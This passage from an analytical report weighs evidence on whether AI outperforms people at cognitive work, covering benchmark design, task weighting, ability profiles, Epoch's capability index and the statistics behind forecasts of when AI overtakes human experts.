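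OpenAI's figures also don't compare the agents with people. Employees sometimes need a colleague's help too, so 46 per cent without help could be far below human performance or fairly close to it on the hardest work. The agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them.

### Tasks and jobs

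An AI that does better than a worker on a sample of tasks can't necessarily do the worker's job. An occupation could qualify for GDPval even if 40 per cent of its weighted tasks were not digital, so an AI that won every comparison might still be unable to do those tasks. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need confidential data, a company's own software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs such as tutoring and project management, which depend on working with clients or a team.

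#### Reliability

A manager needs to know not only how often the AI succeeds but which tasks it will succeed at. With GPT-5's figures, an expert who had to check everything needed 360 minutes per task on average. Suppose the expert knew in advance which 39 per cent of tasks GPT-5 would do well, delegated those without checking them and did the rest alone. The average would fall to

0.39 × 4.5 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 248 minutes

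The time saved rises from 44 minutes to 156 minutes, although the AI is no better at the tasks. A new employee also makes mistakes, but colleagues gradually learn what they can trust the employee with, and the employee learns from being corrected. One-shot tests don't measure either kind of learning.

#### The cost of errors

A win rate counts every loss equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often found it acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They rated about 29 per cent of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. About 3 per cent of the losing work was rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

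An invented example shows how much rare disasters can matter. In GDPval, an expert's work cost $361 per task and an expert's review of the AI's work cost $86. Suppose that the AI's work costs $1, that the AI makes a disastrous mistake in 2 per cent of tasks and the expert in 0.2 per cent, and that a reviewer catches four in five of the AI's disasters and can fix them at no extra cost. If each disaster costs L dollars, the expected cost per task is

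- Expert alone: 361 + 0.002L
- AI alone: 1 + 0.02L
- AI with expert review: 87 + 0.004L

| Cost of a disaster | Expert alone | AI alone | AI with expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $371 | $101 | $107 |
| $20,000 | $401 | $401 | $167 |
| $50,000 | $461 | $1,001 | $287 |

The quality of the AI's work is the same in every row. The AI is the cheapest choice when a disaster costs $5,000, but when a disaster costs $50,000, it is more than twice as expensive as the expert, even though it does the task itself for almost nothing. A marketing department might therefore use the AI alone for work that a hospital would never let it do unchecked.

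With these numbers, a reviewer is worth paying for once a disaster costs more than about $5,400. The expert would still have a job, mainly checking the AI's work. Brand and Burnham similarly expect high benchmark scores to lead people to do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. Hong found no model that met the employee standard at Epoch AI, so staff there would still have a lot to check.

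## Combining many tests into one verdict

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index suggest opposite answers to whether AI beats people at "most cognitive tasks". Combining such results into one verdict requires deciding how much each kind of work counts. The claim that AI wins in "every domain" requires no such weighting, but whether it is true depends on how finely we divide cognitive work into domains.

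### What "most" depends on

Let xᵢ be 1 if the AI is ahead on task type i and 0 if it isn't, and let wᵢ be the weight of that type, with all the weights adding up to 1. The share of cognitive work on which the AI is ahead is then

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Tests can supply the x values but not the weights. The table uses invented figures.

| Type of task | AI ahead? | Share of benchmarks | Share of working hours |
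|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Solving maths problems | Yes | 20% | 5% |
| Writing code | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| Drafting reports | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| Planning work with other people | No | 20% | 60% |
| **AI ahead on** | | **80%** | **40%** |

One person could report that the AI beats people at most cognitive tasks and another that it doesn't, without disagreeing about a single test.

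Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them can lower the AI's share, because people stop spending time on work that AI takes over. If the workers in the table handed all their coding to the AI and changed nothing else, its share would fall from 40 to 33 per cent, even though it had become no worse. Using the hours from a fixed year would solve this.

Weighting by occupation requires deciding whether large occupations should count more than small ones. GDPval chose occupations by their total wages, but its published set has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so they all count equally.

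The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects this approach in its benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, because AI's impact is concentrated in certain fields and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their choice of domains is reasonable for tracking frontier models, which is their purpose. But it can't support a claim about most cognitive tasks, because two of the 11 domains are AI alignment and AI that improves itself, and very few people work on either.

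Scoring AI on a list of mental abilities avoids counting jobs. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows individuals to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, so a few abilities can represent thousands of tasks. But researchers can't test an ability directly, so they have to choose tasks to represent it. Weighting ten abilities equally is also no less arbitrary than weighting 44 occupations equally.

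### What "every" requires

A claim that AI outperforms humans in every domain is false if AI loses in even one, so the verdict depends on which domains are listed, not on how they are weighted. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on mental tests, groups narrow abilities into broad ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones.

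An AI that beats everyone at each narrow ability must also beat everyone on the average of those abilities. The reverse isn't true, so splitting domains more finely can turn a true claim false but not the other way around. In the extreme case each task is its own domain, and someone will always know their own family's history better than any AI. People therefore need to agree on a list of domains before testing the claim.

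Even a true claim is hard to confirm. Suppose the AI really is ahead in 100 domains, and the test in each domain detects its lead 95 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 100 detect it is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent

| Number of domains | Chance that every test detects the lead |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 80 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If an AI is ahead on every task, five of the 100 tests will, on average, fail to detect its lead. We should therefore expect about 95 wins and five unclear results, and it would be wrong to count the unclear results as losses.

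For a 95 per cent chance that all 100 tests succeed, each would have to detect the lead about 99.95 per cent of the time. If each test wrongly reports a lead 5 per cent of the time, as is standard, this takes about 2.2 times as many observations per domain. The extra observations are affordable when a program marks the answers, but much less so for a test like TasteVal, in which one expert's run costs about $9,000.

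Running many tests also increases the risk of false wins. If the AI and people were equally good in all 100 domains, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one such test wrongly put the AI ahead. A few wins picked from many results are weak evidence unless the report also gives the other results.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its list of ten abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, leaving out physical abilities such as motor skills. Each ability is worth up to 10 points. Graders give an AI tasks adapted from tests for people, and its AGI score is the sum of its points across the ten abilities.

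| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

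The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so its scores are well out of date.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If the first three abilities counted for 20 points each and the other seven shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score 74.

The kind of average can matter even more than the weights. GPT-5's total of 57 is an arithmetic mean, which hides its complete failure at storing memories. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten results, would be zero because of that one result. But the geometric mean is also very sensitive to small differences between very low results. A single point for storing memories would have raised it from zero to 49, while raising the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 58.

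Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the first problem themselves. An AI that scored 90 but stored no memories would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results. Although the overall score is an average, they reserve the term AGI for a score of 100, which requires full marks for every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of AGI because they don't meet this requirement, and notes that the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

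The grading is fairly loose, since anyone can assess a model by hand from the task descriptions, and two graders could reach different totals. The standard is also a description of a highly proficient adult rather than a score measured by giving a group of people the same tests.

### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell and colleagues, 16 March 2026) requires measured human scores. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

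For each faculty k, the AI's result is the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms:

Pₖ = 100 × (people who score below the AI on k) / (people tested)

The framework doesn't add the ten percentages together. It has no real scores yet, only profiles of three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition poorly, and they launched a public competition to build better ones.

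Percentiles can make a rare profile sound average. One hypothetical system scores above the human median in all ten faculties. If people's ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) would match it.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose people take ten tests, one for each faculty, and every two scores correlate at 0.5. We can model each score as a separate draw for that faculty minus one draw shared by all ten, with all 11 draws independent and from the same distribution. A person then scores above the median on every test only if the shared draw is the smallest of the 11, which happens for one person in 11. An AI could therefore beat the human median on all ten tests, which about 90 per cent of people fail to do, without excelling at any of them.

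Some of the framework's categories also overlap, so an AI that can't plan will lose marks for both executive functions and problem solving. And once an AI beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise further.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with the tasks instead, using 18 rubrics to describe how much of each ability a question demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Applying the rubrics to common benchmarks also shows what each one actually measures.

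A system's ability on a scale can then be defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR's horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Suppose a task has a demand of 4 for understanding other people and 2 for quantitative reasoning, and an AI has abilities of 3 and 5. The AI's average ability of 4 exceeds the task's average demand of 3, but the AI will probably fail because its ability to understand other people is too low. Zhou and colleagues use the demand levels to predict whether a system will succeed on new tasks, including ones from benchmarks it hasn't taken.

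Their scales don't depend on any group of people, so an ability level keeps its meaning even if the human population changes. For the same reason, the scales can't show whether AI has overtaken people unless people do the same tasks. An AI model rates the tasks' demands, and any demand it overlooks will be missing from the profiles. The published profiles date from early 2025 and describe models that are now obsolete.

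Averaging such a profile would again require choosing weights. *Scales++* lists 16 dimensions, five of which are kinds of knowledge, so an equal average would give knowledge a weight of 31 per cent. *A Definition of AGI* gives general knowledge 10 per cent.

### One number for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the opposite approach and gives each AI model a single number. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

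1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI-1, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, so GPT-5's expected score is 72 per cent.

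The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. It therefore keeps working when old benchmarks become saturated.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's score probably changed because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index.

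Small gaps on the index mean little because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 this summer, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

The mix of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. If developers publish many maths tests and few tests of negotiation, maths will have more influence on the index, whatever its share of human work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier AI, not to compare AI with people. The official index doesn't place people on its scale, so a score of 166 can't show whether a model outperforms them.

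### The jagged profile

Adding people to the index would not be enough, because its formula can't describe how AI and people differ. If an AI has a higher C than a person, the formula gives it a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty. In practice, AI often beats people on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. OpenAI's o3 beat virologists on questions in their own speciality in 2025, but when ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, came out in 2026, the best AI model scored far below the average human tester. Unless virologists would also score far below that average, no pair of C values, one for AI and one for people, can fit both results.

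Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar. A single index hides this unevenness because it is designed to reduce all the scores to one number. A system that earned 5.7 points for every ability would match GPT-5's total of 57, but it would be worse at maths and have a working long-term memory.

An index also hides differences between AI models. In Lee's separate figures for two fields, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, although its overall score was lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

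AI's weaknesses have changed as models have improved. In April 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* rated AI as superhuman at reading and recalling information and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours. By November, according to Mollick's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the remaining weaknesses had become harder to describe. Mollick's definition of AGI requires a system to match most experts at most intellectual work done on computers, and Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets it.

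Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. There were no public instructions for controlling the keys, but the model worked out how to do it and wrote six games on its first try. It did less well when asked to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next looked like a children's game. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

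These are one user's impressions, and no human attempted the same tasks. But the impressions are consistent with Epoch's finding that the models scoring highest on the index can still miss the main point of a piece of research.

### Can strong abilities make up for weak ones?

Some researchers think a few weak abilities will keep AI from broadly replacing people. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. Burnell and colleagues similarly expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how each faculty affects practical work.

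The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index offer some support. Agents that could write good reports and code often failed because they couldn't inspect and correct a 3D model. The failed research papers in the shadow evaluation are another example, since excellent engineering couldn't make up for the wrong conclusion the agents had drawn from their first experiments.

The opposing view is that strong abilities or tools can make up for weak abilities. On its own, GPT-4o lost most comparisons with human writers, but it won most of them with OpenScholar's search and citation software. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 at its lowest reasoning setting with software that helped it remember its work than at its highest setting without that software.

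*A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, models use a very large working memory in place of long-term storage, and search engines in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these substitutes create an illusion of general ability and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

Whether a workaround should count depends on the claim. A historian or an AI that looks up a date has shown skill at searching, not memory. But a client who wants an accurate report doesn't care which skill produced it. If the claim is that AI outperforms people at tasks, tools should count, provided the people can use them too.

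The evidence so far suggests that tools compensate well for some AI weaknesses and poorly for others. Software can store notes, find papers and do arithmetic, so poor memory or recall need not prevent an AI from doing a job. Agents have no reliable tool for judging which findings matter or when to abandon a plan. In the shadow evaluation, AI reviewers pointed out many of the serious faults, but the agents failed to fix them.

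People can fill these gaps. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to design a business that needed only 20 minutes of human attention a month. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of business students, and suspected that with a few hours of human work a week it could become a real attempt at a business. So a weak ability can keep an AI from replacing people but leave it almost as useful to them.

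### One champion or many

The verdict also depends on whether the AI has to beat one excellent person, a different champion in each field, or a team of champions working together. *A Definition of AGI* uses a single well-educated adult as its standard and rejects a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's knowledge and skills.

The first two standards can be very far apart. If 100 people are ranked in ten fields, and skill in one field is unrelated to skill in another, the champion of each field should stand at about the 99th percentile by the earlier formula, n/(n + 1). The best all-rounder would average only about the 73rd, because averages over ten fields have a standard deviation of about nine percentile points and the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of 50. An AI at the 90th percentile in every field would easily beat the best all-rounder but lose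 to all ten champions. Real skills are related, so the actual gap is smaller, but it still exists.

The AI results also come from different systems. OpenAI's system won at AtCoder, Nvidia's won the informatics olympiad, separate bots led the Metaculus Cup, and internal models from different companies solved famous maths problems. Together, these results compare a group of top AI systems with human champions. They don't show that any one system could have achieved all of them with the same set-up.

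A team of human champions is the hardest standard, because its members can divide a project among themselves. The table shows invented chances of success for a project that needs all three stages to go well.

| | Design | Analysis | Writing | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best all-rounder | 70% | 90% | 70% | 44% |
| Team of specialists | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| AI | 95% | 95% | 60% | 54% |

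The AI beats the all-rounder on the whole project. It also beats the specialists at design and analysis, but loses to them as a team because its writing is weaker. If misunderstandings between the specialists ruined a quarter of their projects, though, the team's success rate would fall to 55 per cent, about the same as the AI's.

The right standard depends on the claim. A professor choosing between an AI and one assistant needs only the first comparison. Claiming that AI is "better than the best humans in every field" requires beating each field's champion, and claiming that it could replace a whole laboratory requires beating the team. None of these comparisons rules out a mixed team. If the AI in the table did the design and analysis and the specialist did the writing, the project would succeed 81 per cent of the time, assuming nothing went wrong in the handover.

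## Estimating when AI overtakes humans

Once it is clear which people AI has to beat, researchers can try to estimate when it did or will. They usually fit a line to past results and extend it.

### Reading a date from a trend

The method needs a ratio of AI performance to the human baseline. TasteVal's compute multiplier is one example, since it compares the computing time that experts and a model need to reach the same score. Researchers plot the ratio against each model's release date on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 looks as large as a rise from 1 to 2. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line. If the ratio is M₀ today and doubles every D months, after t months it is

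M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/D)

The crossover comes when M reaches 1, so the time until then is

t* = D × log₂(1/M₀)

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, so at that rate the multiplier would reach 1 after 3 × log₂(1/0.84), or about 0.75 months. If realistic conditions halve the multiplier to 0.42, as withholding the scoring rule roughly did in TasteVal, reaching 1 would take 3.75 months, because halving always adds exactly one doubling time. Newer models have since passed the experts, and Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 would still be 1.15 after halving.

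These dates are less precise than they look. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.8's multiplier runs from 0.45 to 1.78, so even if the doubling time were exactly 3.0 months, the crossover could have come anywhere from 2.5 months before that model to 3.5 months after it. The doubling time is also uncertain, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. To combine the two uncertainties, researchers can draw new sets of tasks and runs at random from the original data, refit the line each time and record where it crosses 1. The middle 95 per cent of those dates is the interval for the crossover.

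Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier. All the models were tested on the same few tasks, so a different set of tasks would probably raise or lower most of the scores together and change the slope of the trend less. The estimated date when AI overtakes humans depends on the level of the scores as well as the slope, so it is less certain than the doubling time, which depends only on the slope.

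If the human baseline came from better experts who needed only 1/k of the computing time, every multiplier would fall by a factor of k and the crossover would come D × log₂ k months later. The table shows the months until the crossover, starting from Opus 4.8's 0.84.

| Human baseline | Doubling every 1.7 months | Every 3.0 months | Every 5.0 months | Every 14.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal's best experts | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
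| Twice as efficient | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 17.5 |
| Four times as efficient | 3.8 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Ten times as efficient | 6.1 | 10.7 | 17.9 | 50.0 |

Nobody has measured how much better the world's best researchers would do on these tasks. Even a tenfold difference would delay the crossover by less than a year at the recent pace, though the delay would have been almost four years at the pace before December 2025.

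### Testing for a change of pace

A single straight line fits the compute multipliers badly, because the scores grew slowly at first and then quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore looked for a break with a Chow test, which asks whether two separate lines fit much better than one. With R₁ for the squared error left by one line, R₂ for the error left by two, and n for the number of models, the test statistic is

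F = ((R₁ − R₂)/2) / (R₂/(n − 4))

They calculated F for a break at each model's release date that left at least three models on each side, and chose the date with the largest F, 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. One line left 18 per cent of the variation among the 17 frontier models unexplained, and two lines left 4 per cent. The unrounded figures give an F of 26.5.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and searching for the best break date exaggerates the improvement. To allow for this, Jaffe and Sherburn generated 3,000 artificial data sets with no break and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in 1,000 produced an F statistic as large as the observed 26.5. The date of the break is less certain, because it fell at GPT-5.2's release in only 48 per cent of resampled data sets. Before the break, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, with an interval from 6.6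 to 54 months.

The performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores computing time, showed no significant break. Its largest F was 7.2, and 12 per cent of the artificial data sets produced an F at least that large by chance. With a single trend line fitted to all its values, the multiplier doubles every 14.6 months. But the largest F was at the same December date, so there may have been a smaller acceleration that 17 models were too few to confirm.

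The two measures come from the same runs. Most of their disagreement arises because extra computing time brings smaller and smaller gains.

| Period | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-5 (2025) | 0.03 to 0.12, up 4 times | 0.22 to 0.53, up 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 0.12 to 2.30, up 19 times | 0.53 to 1.14, up 2.2 times |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier doubled about 4.3 times while the performance multiplier rose by 0.61, so each doubling added roughly 0.14 to the performance multiplier. That is an increase of about a quarter for a model at 0.53 and about an eighth for a model at 1.14. The compute multiplier can therefore keep doubling at a steady rate while final scores rise by a smaller percentage each time.

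Both multipliers equal 1 when a model matches the expert, so they differ less in the crossover date they imply than in how fast they show AI's lead growing. If researchers found an expert whose final score was 20 per cent higher, AI would need 3.8 months to catch up on the performance trend (14.6 × log₂ 1.2). On the compute trend, it would need 4.3 months, or about 1.4 doublings (0.2/0.14) of 3.0 months each. Doubling times of 3.0 and 14.6 months can therefore describe almost the same progress.

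### When the line bends

A forecaster who fitted the compute multiplier in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had just scored 0.12, would have found a doubling time of 14.0 months and predicted that AI would match the experts in mid-2029. AI matched them in 2026, about three years earlier.

Earlier data may also contain a break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, found that general capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the paper's threshold of 2 times for an acceleration.

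Trends can also slow down. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's time-horizon data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Its model treats the basic language model and the step-by-step reasoning added later as separate sources of progress. The sigmoid fitted much better than an exponential within that model, and the paper argues that continued growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A comparison with METR's own exponential is less rigorous because the sigmoid model has more adjustable parameters.

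Early data can't easily tell the two curves apart. On a sigmoid with ceiling K, a quantity h grows at the rate

r(1 − h/K)

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10 per cent slower than at the start, so a 3.0-month doubling time has lengthened to about 3.3 months, which is well inside TasteVal's interval. Growth hadn't visibly slowed by November 2026, when METR's updated horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, but a trend that fits past data well could still level off later.

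Different skills also improve at different rates, even within one benchmark. The models tested in TasteVal had closed about half the gap between a naive prediction of experimental results and the best possible prediction. If the fitted trend holds, they won't close 90 per cent of it until October 2030. The compute multiplier passed 1 long before that, so models evidently don't need to predict results well to beat the experts on these tasks, though they might need to in a field where each experiment takes a month.

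AI's performance on ordinary office work has also improved more slowly than TasteVal's compute multiplier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. AI's success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

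A success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the forecast has to extend the trend in the odds of success instead. The odds rose from 1.5 to about 2.3 in 15 months. At the same growth rate, they would reach about 11 at the start of 2030, a success rate of 92 per cent. Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 per cent by 2030. However, their standard is work of "minimally sufficient quality", which AI could meet without outperforming a skilled worker.

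### Forecasts that missed

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra went higher because there were signs that progress had sped up.

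Within weeks, METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, half the forecast, with ten months left. On 5 March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The January forecast had assumed a doubling about every five months, but going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months, which is close to the pace METR measured in November. The new forecast may be impossible to check, because Cotra doubted that METR could build enough long tasks.

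In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes making a similar mistake. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Professional researchers underestimated progress in mathematics by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes.

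Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of that year, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the result was 81. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and later raised this to 75 per cent. However, the scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue.

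### Two forecasts for broad thresholds

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, their term for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

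The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

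| What they extended | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

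The dates agree well, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on evidence from Anthropic's staff and data, so an error in either source would shift every date that depends on it.

The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026 the group reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change.

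The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in a survey conducted in April and May 2026 and published in June. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster put the 50 per cent point at 2047.

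Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date omit the condition attached to it. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

#### How much is definition?

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a large expert survey by Grace and colleagues that put "high-level machine intelligence" at 2047 and "full automation of labor" at 2116. The review attributes the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to use the machines. But AI Impacts, which documents the survey, defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. High-level machine intelligence requires unaided AI to do every task better and more cheaply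 than people. AI that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to the two phrases.

Definitions explain less of the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. Beating the 90th percentile is easier than beating top experts, which should make the institute's date earlier. But its panel also had to allow time for the system to go on sale, for its cost to fall to at most five times that of human labour, and for most panelists to accept that it met the definition. Those conditions could add some years, but they seem unlikely to add more than 20.

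The slowdown assumption accounts for a little more. If a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance without a slowdown, and sees a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35 per cent. The panel also answered before METR's report and AI's autumn results in mathematics.

#### How much is pace?

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, whose definition is not in dispute. The median expert expected the longest 80 per cent horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings from Mythos's score, which would take until early 2027 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or until October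 2026 at the pace in METR's latest update.

The panel expected much slower progress on software than has happened. This doesn't show that it is wrong about every other occupation, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that whether it is also wrong about other occupations is the main point in dispute. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that it does, but think progress elsewhere will depend on collecting data from fields such as law or medicine, which a faster AI laboratory can't do by itself. On that view, METR's report is a good reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner, but no reason to expect a shorter wait between that and AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI caused less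 of it than the 1.7 figure implies.

#### Putting TasteVal into a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive such forecasts are to how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general capability rises. In the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's August settings had taste doubling about every 8 points on Epoch's index. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations of the model using the 4.6-point figure.

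| Result | Kokotajlo's August settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better taste alone makes research accelerate ever faster | 51% of simulations | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

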